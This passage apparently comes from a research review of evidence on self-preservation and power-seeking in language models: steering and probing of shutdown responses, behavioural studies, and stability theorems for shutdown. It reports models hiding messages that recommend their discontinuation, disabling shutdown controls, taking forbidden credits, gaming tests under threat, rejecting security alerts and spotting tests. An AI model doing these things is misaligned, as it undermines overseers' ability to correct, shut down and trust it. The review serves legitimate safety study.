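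On questions where the model already preferred the trait answer, Im and Li found that adding the difference of averages lowered the probability of the survival answer by 53 points and of the wealth-seeking answer by 24. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites evidence that such vectors push behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. If the vector measured the strength of the model's preference for survival, adding it should not make a model that already favours survival accept shutdown. The vector seems to act as a correction that works for one group of answers and overshoots or otherwise fails on the rest.

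Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, used separate methods to detect whether a scenario was about shutdown and to steer the model's response. In each scenario, a very small model chose between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP, which accepts its shutdown. Davaripour calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the model's preference for KEEP, averaged this over 24 scenarios, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction. The program tried five strengths and kept the weakest that changed KEEP to STOP without making both answers unlikely.

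On new scenarios, the detector found 75% of the shutdown cases, and 90% of the cases it flagged were about shutdown. But detecting the topic well evidently didn't provide much control over the model's choice. Davaripour presented each scenario twice, swapping the order of the answers. Before steering, the model preferred KEEP in 84 presentations of the detected shutdown scenarios, and steering changed only 2 of them. In both, the model had already chosen STOP when the answers came in the other order, so steering probably changed a choice that was nearly even.

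### Motive, concept or character

A direction for self-preservation could correspond to a motive that makes the model act to stay on. It could also represent a concept that the model uses to interpret and produce text about survival, whether its own or anyone else's. Or it could belong to a character that the model can play, such as a film computer that refuses to be switched off.

The way these vectors are made supports the last two readings. Multiple-choice vectors come from comparing the same question with different answers attached, so they may represent the answer's topic. Persona vectors come from comparing responses written under instructions to show a trait or its opposite, which is much like asking the model to play two characters. Zou and colleagues saw a related problem when they used their directions to monitor a model's writing. Their indicator for immorality became active at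 the words "use the gun" even in harmless text, and they suggest that it may not reliably track intent, if the model has any.

The behavioural results also mostly fit the idea that the model is playing a character. Models made risky choices more often in SurvivalBench when the prompt asked for secret thoughts or told them that their mission came first. A fixed motive could also respond to circumstances, though. Qwen's large response to steering shows that its vector has some influence on its choices, but this fits both readings, because making a model play a self-preserving character more strongly would also change what it chooses. Lu and colleagues take no position on whether models have a personality.

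Some of Davaripour's scenarios are about shutting down the model itself, and others are about shutting down another process. In the new scenarios that the detector found, the model preferred KEEP in 33 of 68 presentations about itself and in 51 of 76 about another process. This model's preference for KEEP therefore doesn't look like a special concern for its own survival. It could be a general reluctance to stop things or a response to the scenarios' wording. Davaripour cautions that the KEEP and STOP labels do not imply any motive.

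To separate the three readings, an experiment should measure actions and avoid prompts that invite a story about survival. Suppose a model is sorting documents and sees, in a routine list of scheduled jobs, one that will end its own process in ten minutes. The model can postpone that job, but doing so lowers its score on the task. In a second version, the job will end an unrelated process. In a third, the model has already sorted every document, so staying on no longer helps. The researchers would also ask the model to summarise a history of a ruler trying to stay in power, and would repeat the sorting task after telling it to play either a program that fears shutdown or one that is content to be replaced.

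They would make the direction beforehand and take readings just before the model acts. Each reading of the direction predicts a different pattern:

| Test | Concept | Character | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the ruler's history | high reading | low reading | low reading |
| Own process about to end, no role given | high only if the model is thinking about survival | depends on the character it plays by default | high reading, and it pays to postpone |
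| Another process about to end | similar to its own | depends on the character | lower than for its own |
| All documents sorted | little change | depends on the character | still pays to postpone |
| Told to play a program content to be replaced | still high if the text discusses survival | reading falls and it stops postponing | still pays to postpone |

The row on sorted documents tests for a terminal motive in the same way as the proposed experiment with parcel-delivering robots.

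The researchers would then change the activations during the same tasks. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction that controls a behaviour should produce the behaviour, and removing the direction should suppress it. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it, so that the reading becomes zero. If the direction is a motive, removing it should stop the model from paying to postpone its own shutdown but leave it able to summarise the ruler's history. If the direction is only a concept, removing it should damage the summary and have little effect on postponing. Zou and colleagues also recommend putting the removed activity back to see whether the behaviour returns. The researchers should also remove random directions as a control.

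A character will be hardest to separate from a motive, because the difference may be one of degree. A model that protects itself only when a prompt casts it as a frightened computer is playing a part. But if a model plays the same self-preserving character by default, in every task and language, and keeps making sacrifices to stay on even when researchers assign it a different role, then it is disposed, in the ordinary sense, to preserve itself, even if it first learned to do so from stories about robots.

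## How signatures and tendencies change from one environment to another

A model's behaviour is stable in an everyday sense if the model plays the same character in every task. Stability in an internal signature can mean at least four different things, and testing for one may reveal little about the others.

### Location, reading, effect and power

Suppose an agent in an office building collects key cards. A group of activations in its network tracks how many cards each route would leave it holding, and the agent takes the route with the higher number. If researchers move the agent to a new building, they can check whether four things stay the same:

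- **Location.** Do the same activations still track the cards?
- **Reading.** Does a probe trained in the old building still give the right number? It could fail even if the location is the same. If those activations are twice as large in bigger buildings, the probe will report six cards when there are three.
- **Effect.** If the researchers raise the number for one route, does the agent still switch to it?
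- **Relation to power.** Does the route with the higher number still lead to more POWER?

A signature can lose its relation to power even if the network doesn't change and the signature keeps its location, reading and effect. In the old building, each card opens a different room where the agent can settle. With independent uniform rewards, a route with five cards has a POWER of 5/6 and a route with one card has 1/2. In the new building, all the cards open the same room, so both routes have a POWER of 1/2. If the one-card route also passes a second room that is never locked, its POWER is 2/3, and the agent loses power by choosing the five-card route. By the two-environment argument, no internal state could keep its relation to power in every building.

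An agent can still be seeking power when an effect is unstable. If the agent wanted the cards only for the rooms they open, it would stop collecting them once it learned that they all open the same room. The card count would then stop affecting the agent's route because the agent still cares about its options, and extra cards don't add any.

Several large studies from 2026 measured only models' behavior, so they can show how a tendency changes with the setting but not whether any internal feature changes with it.

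### Twelve factors in eleven settings

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute placed 23 language models in 11 simulated settings, most of them workplaces, where a model could act against people's wishes. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) calls such acts unsanctioned behaviour. In one setting, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. In another, a user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model could fail to send it.

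The experiment varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that weighs consequences. These were whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's goals, whether the model was under threat, whether people would review its actions, whether the unsanctioned act would work, and whether anyone could read its reasoning. The six non-strategic factors were instructions to avoid misbehaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tags around the model's reasoning.

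The study analyses 628,653 runs with a logistic model, which describes the odds of an unsanctioned act (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't):

odds = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + ... + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Fᵢ is the value of factor i, cᵢ is its estimated effect, and b is a baseline. Each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so a factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 2% to about 4% and a rate of 50% to about 67%. When the researchers pooled several models and settings, they estimated a separate baseline for each pair of model and setting but assumed that each factor had the same effect in all of them.

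Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each improved the model's fit to the data. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then contribute 60 units if they are added to the model first and 50 if they are added after the non-strategic ones. The average is 55, so their share of the total improvement is 55%.

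The strategic share was slightly over half overall, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. Unsanctioned behaviour therefore depended about as much on incentives as on things like instructions and filler. The share also depends on which factors the researchers chose and how prominently they presented them, so an even split doesn't mean that the models are half strategic. Järviniemi and colleagues are unsure how to interpret the figure.

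The strategic share also differed greatly between settings, even between the chip-purchase email and the message-sorting task, which have similar themes and structures. When the researchers excluded the four settings where the unsanctioned act could most easily have an innocent explanation, the strategic share fell substantially for the more capable half of the models. Much of the effect of goal conflict in those models had come from the chip-purchase email. The newest Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for confirmation first, which counted as unsanctioned but could simply be prudent.

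Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted the logistic model separately to each of the 253 pairs of model and setting. Where a goal instruction or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects, and the effects of oversight were even less consistent. Irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and had almost no effect on Google's.

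Whether the unsanctioned act would work made little difference to the models' behavior. An agent that sought power as a means to its goals should care a great deal about this, so the result is some evidence that the models weren't driven strongly by consequences. But the models may have missed the information, because the researchers often conveyed it with a subtle hint, such as a calendar entry showing that the user would soon meet the person the email was for, while they discussed threats and goal conflicts over several paragraphs.

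### Why changes say more than rates

The raw rates from the same study would be a poor guide to any general tendency. The table compares two models in four of the settings.

| Unsanctioned behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Not sending the email about the chip purchase | 59% | 0% |
| Hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI | 3% | 0% |
| Failing to flag an incorrect automated decision | 30% | 92% |
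| Recommending deployment despite evidence of cheating | 0.5% | 89% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks worse in the top two rows, and GPT-4o looks far worse in the bottom two, partly because the settings measure different things. In the deployment task, for example, many models often failed to read all the transcripts they were assigned to review, so a high rate may reflect carelessness or confusion.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how behaviour changes when one feature of the situation changes. Suppose one model interferes with a shutdown script in 40% of runs, whether the script would shut down that model or an unrelated program. A second model interferes in 2% of runs when the script targets an unrelated program and in 10% when it targets the model itself, so its odds of interfering rise by a factor of 5.4. Only the second model's behaviour depends on whether the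 script would shut it down. The first model may be more dangerous because it interferes more often, but its interference may just be a habit of meddling with scripts.

The two explanations predict different behavior in new settings. A habit of meddling with scripts should carry over to other scripts, while a concern for survival should carry over to threats that involve no script. A low rate of interference is also ambiguous, because a model may care little about survival or may be reluctant to disturb processes that people have set up.

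The message-sorting task allows a rough comparison of this type. In different versions, the message recommended discontinuing the AI, cancelling planned improvements to it, or cancelling its wider rollout. Across all models, the assistant hid the message in about 6%, 5% and 5% of runs respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro hid it in 25%, 21% and 20%. These similar rates give little sign of a special concern for survival, though all three messages threaten something that an agent seeking influence might want to keep.

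Comparing conditions can mislead if researchers have tuned one of them. In the first versions of their settings, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised the settings until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers use the same results to choose a scenario and to draw conclusions from it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not it is under threat. Researchers write 20 versions of a scenario with a threat and run each version 20 times. There is a 79% chance that at least one version produces three or more cases of misbehaviour, a rate of at least 15%. If they keep that version and rerun it without the threat, they can expect a rate of about 5%. The threat will seem to have tripled the rate when it had no effect. Rerunning the chosen version with the threat would show that the high rate was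 due to chance. But if the researchers had also adjusted the wording to produce more misbehaviour when the threat was present, removing the threat could reduce misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to survival.

Järviniemi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by testing each revision on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the 12 factors. But they oversampled the conditions they expected to cause misbehaviour, with a goal conflict in 75% of runs, so some bias may remain. These precautions also don't make the settings typical of ordinary use.

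Some models could tell that the settings were artificial. Claude Haiku 4.5 voiced some suspicion that it was being tested in 91% of the deployment reviews that the researchers checked, but in 19% of the runs with the chip-purchase email. In one transcript from another task, it recognised the test and refused to take part, which counted as unsanctioned behaviour because it had not reported a security incident. A difference in results between two settings can therefore reflect how obvious the test is. The researchers considered estimating how suspicion affected behaviour, but their data gave no strong evidence either way.

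### Useful and useless shortcuts

A more direct test of whether a model responds to incentives is to leave a tempting action available but remove its benefit. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this in *Instrumental Choices* with seven computer tasks, each offering an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to cover a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team. In another, it had to protect a training run from automatic termination and could disable the shutdown controls.

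Each task came in eight versions, and ten models tried every version three times. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). In the baseline version, where the rules forbade a useful shortcut, they took it in 4 of 210 runs (1.9%).

In two further versions, the rules permitted the shortcut, which helped complete the task in one and was useless in the other. Models took the useful shortcut in about 17 of 210 runs, 6.2 percentage points more often than in the baseline. They took the useless one in about 1 of 210 runs, 7.6 points less often than the useful one. Permission alone can't explain this difference, since the rules permitted both. If the models simply tended to try any tool within reach, we would expect similar numbers in both versions.

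Usefulness for the assigned task therefore affected what the models did. An agent that wants only to finish its task would show the same pattern, so the comparison doesn't show that the models value credits or continued operation more generally. The result seems to conflict with *Propensity Inference*, which found that whether an unsanctioned act would work made little difference. But the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* helped with an assigned task, and the agent could see as it worked whether it was making progress.

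Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. Models then took the forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs. Telling them the task was critical made no difference, and adding that their existence was at stake lowered the rate by half a percentage point.

These averages depend heavily on a few combinations of model and task. Two Gemini models produced 66% of the cases, and three of the seven tasks produced 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut that the scoring counted. In the same blocked budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Because the cases are so clustered, the 210 runs provide far less evidence than 210 independent tests would.

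Small changes to the setting could also remove much of the tendency. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three most affected tasks, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes, tested separately, reduced this to 4 of 18: adding a reminder of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. Being able to file a report would give an agent with a firm goal of getting credits little reason to stop.

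### One threat, several reactions

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven models administer a Linux computer through ten tasks in a row. In some runs, they told the model in its instructions that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In some, they told it that people would review its approach for shortcuts. An automated judge looked for attempts to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required.

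| Condition | Share of tasks flagged as power-seeking |
|---|---|
| No threat or review | 2.00% |
| Threat only | 1.00% |
| Review only | 2.14% |
| Threat and review | 2.14% |

Each condition covered 700 tasks, so these percentages correspond to 14, 7, 15 and 15 cases. People checked the 51 flagged cases and rejected 11. The numbers are too small to show that a threat reduces power-seeking, but they also don't support the idea that threats generally increase it.

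The average does not show how differently the models reacted. Under threat, GPT-5.2 more often gamed the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 more often went back to repair failed tasks and openly said that it wanted to get above 70%, and Grok 4 more often rejected a genuine security alert that told it to stop work. Researchers who looked for only one of these reactions as a signature of self-preservation would have missed the other two.

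Power-seeking was also more common in longer tasks. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The relationship held when Azarm and colleagues controlled for differences between tasks, but among individual models it was clear only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini often started on later tasks in the queue before anyone had assigned them, which the researchers attribute partly to hallucination. A longer run also gives any model more chances to do something the judge will flag.

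### Steering effects that reverse

Experiments on activations can test whether an internal feature keeps its effect from one environment to another. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning that it may not. The paper tested difference-of-averages vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personality, opinions and AI risk.

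The vector's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's preference for the trait answer at seven steering strengths. If the preference rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as the strength goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 0.5. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the trait answer less likely.

For several sets, the slope was negative on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation came from how the answers were labelled. Steering worked better on questions about accepting correction when the trait answer was labelled B, and on questions about self-awareness when it was labelled A. Balancing the labels when making the vectors did not remove this effect. A vector that seems to control a model's willingness to accept correction may therefore work partly through the model's tendency to pick a certain letter.

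Tan and colleagues also made steering vectors with one prompt and used them with other prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually worked in the new ones too, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to steer a model to behave in a way it normally doesn't.

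In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of prompt for making steering vectors. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, but the effects varied widely between examples and were often the opposite of what was intended. No prompt type was clearly better than the rest, and vectors made for the same behaviour from different prompt types often pointed in different directions. Since several directions can produce a similar effect, finding similar effects in two cases is not evidence that they come from the same location in the model.

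Steering worked better when the activation differences averaged into a vector pointed in the same direction. Suppose choosing the survival answer raises a certain activation by 1 on 70 questions and lowers it by 1 on 30. The average difference is 0.4, so adding the vector raises the activation, which is the wrong direction for the 30 questions. Researchers can check how consistent the differences are before steering.

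*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examines 36 sets of questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and suggests that a single direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. If so, a failed steering experiment doesn't show that a model lacks a disposition, because the disposition might depend on different directions in different contexts. Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and a model released in 2023, so steering may fail at different rates in current models working as agents.

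### Do probes carry over to new settings?

The value neurons for maths and science questions overlap, which is some evidence of a stable location, but those neurons estimate success, not a motive. The important test of a probe is whether it is still accurate in situations unlike those used to train it.

Davaripour's shutdown detector passed a modest version of this test. Davaripour trained it on scenarios about events such as stopping, retiring or erasing a process, and tested it on other families, including scenarios about handing over work or about who has the authority to order a shutdown. It still found three-quarters of the shutdown scenarios, so it carried over fairly well. But it detected the topic of the text, which a model would need to recognise whether it welcomed shutdown or resisted it.

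Researchers could test for a motive using tasks like those in *Instrumental Choices*. They would train a probe on five tasks to predict, before the agent acts, whether it will take the shortcut, then apply the probe to the other two tasks without retraining. If the probe detects something like an interest in the shortcut's benefit, its readings should be higher when a permitted shortcut is useful than when it is useless, whereas they should be about equal if it detects only that a shortcut exists. The researchers could also steer the agent along the probe's direction in the new tasks to test whether the direction's effect carries over.

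Such a study would need many more runs. Outside researchers can't read the activations of the Gemini models, and none of the other eight models took the shortcut in more than 11 of its 168 runs. Eleven examples are too few to train a reliable probe, let alone to hold some back for testing. Blocking the official procedure would produce more cases, but the probe might then learn to recognise a blocked procedure.

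Evidence from behaviour suggests that some tendencies carry over, at least weakly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right in six existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions. One version used ratings of the abilities each question requires, and another added ratings of how much the question calls for traits such as caution or introversion. On benchmarks the classifiers hadn't been trained on, adding the traits raised the chance of ranking a success above a failure by an average of 1.9 percentage points, and helped for 10 of 12 models. On familiar benchmarks, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. The traits did not include power-seeking, but the result shows that tendencies can help with prediction outside the setting where researchers measured them.

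### A guarantee for nearby environments

Experiments can cover only a limited number of settings, so it would be useful to prove that an agent's behaviour won't change much if its environment changes slightly. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves two results of this type. They focus on shutdown, and an agent counts as safe if it eventually enters a set of shutdown states that it can't leave.

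One result is about policies that are nearly optimal for a known reward function, meaning that from every state they lose less than ε of value compared with the best policy.

Two environments count as close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other. States are close if their rewards are similar and the same actions lead from them to close states. Where each action has a certain result, the distance between states s and s′ is

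d(s, s′) = the largest value, over all actions, of c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (distance between the next states)

The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. Suppose two rooms have no exits and give rewards of 1 and 0.9 at every step. If c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, the distance between the rooms satisfies d = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9d, so d = 0.1. When outcomes are uncertain, the formula uses the smallest amount of probability, weighted by the distance it moves, that must be moved to turn one distribution of outcomes into the other.

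Suppose that in the original environment every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within N steps on average, wherever it starts. The theorem guarantees a distance δ such that, in any environment closer than δ to the original, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. For example, if policies within 0.2 of optimal take at most 10 steps on average in the original environment, then policies within 0.1 of optimal take at most 11 on average in these nearby environments.

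The new environment must also have no other state within √δ of a shutdown state. Gunter and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise by adding a state in which an agent "plays dead". The agent can stay there for a very long time, as if it had shut down, but at each step it has a tiny chance of leaving. Making that chance small enough brings the new environment arbitrarily close to the original, yet nearly optimal policies never truly shut down.

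In their example, every path that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state instead. It is as if a robot's off switch now put it in a standby mode from which it occasionally wakes. The robot could press the same switch for the same reason as before, with no change in its disposition, and go from safe to unsafe under the theorem's definition.

The guarantee doesn't include a size for δ, which may be too small to cover any realistic change. It also requires knowing which reward function the agent pursues, so a proof about the intended reward function won't apply if training gave the agent a different goal, as in CoinRun. Even when the guarantee holds, an agent may resist shutdown for a while or cause harm before it shuts down. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment count as safe, although the agent would then run for up to a million steps on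 average.

The other result applies to a fixed policy, such as a language model with fixed weights, and doesn't require a reward function. Each state corresponds to a point in the space of the model's activations, together with facts about the world that the model can't see. The size of a change in the environment is

½ × |S| × b × (total movement of the points) + (total change in transition probabilities)

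where |S| is the number of states and b limits how quickly the model's choices can change as its activations change. If the change is small enough, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than this size multiplied by

B = (1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states)

Here λ describes how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it can still reach shutdown. If there is one such state and the agent moves from it to a single shutdown state with probability 0.1 at each step, then λ = 0.9 and B = 10 × 11 = 110. A change of size 0.0001 could then reduce the probability of shutdown by at most 1.1 percentage points. For a change of size 0.01, the limit would be 110 percentage points, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 100.

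In a larger environment, even tiny movements add up. If there are 1,000 states, each point moves by 0.001, and b is 1, the change has a size of 500. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may be too weak to be useful in practice, and suggest testing whether agents that satisfy the theorem's conditions also stay safe under larger changes.

They also expect the guarantee to become harder to apply as models improve. A more capable model can better tell a test from real use, so its activations in the two situations will be further apart, and the theorem will allow for a larger change in behaviour. But researchers can measure that distance directly, without waiting for the model to behave differently.
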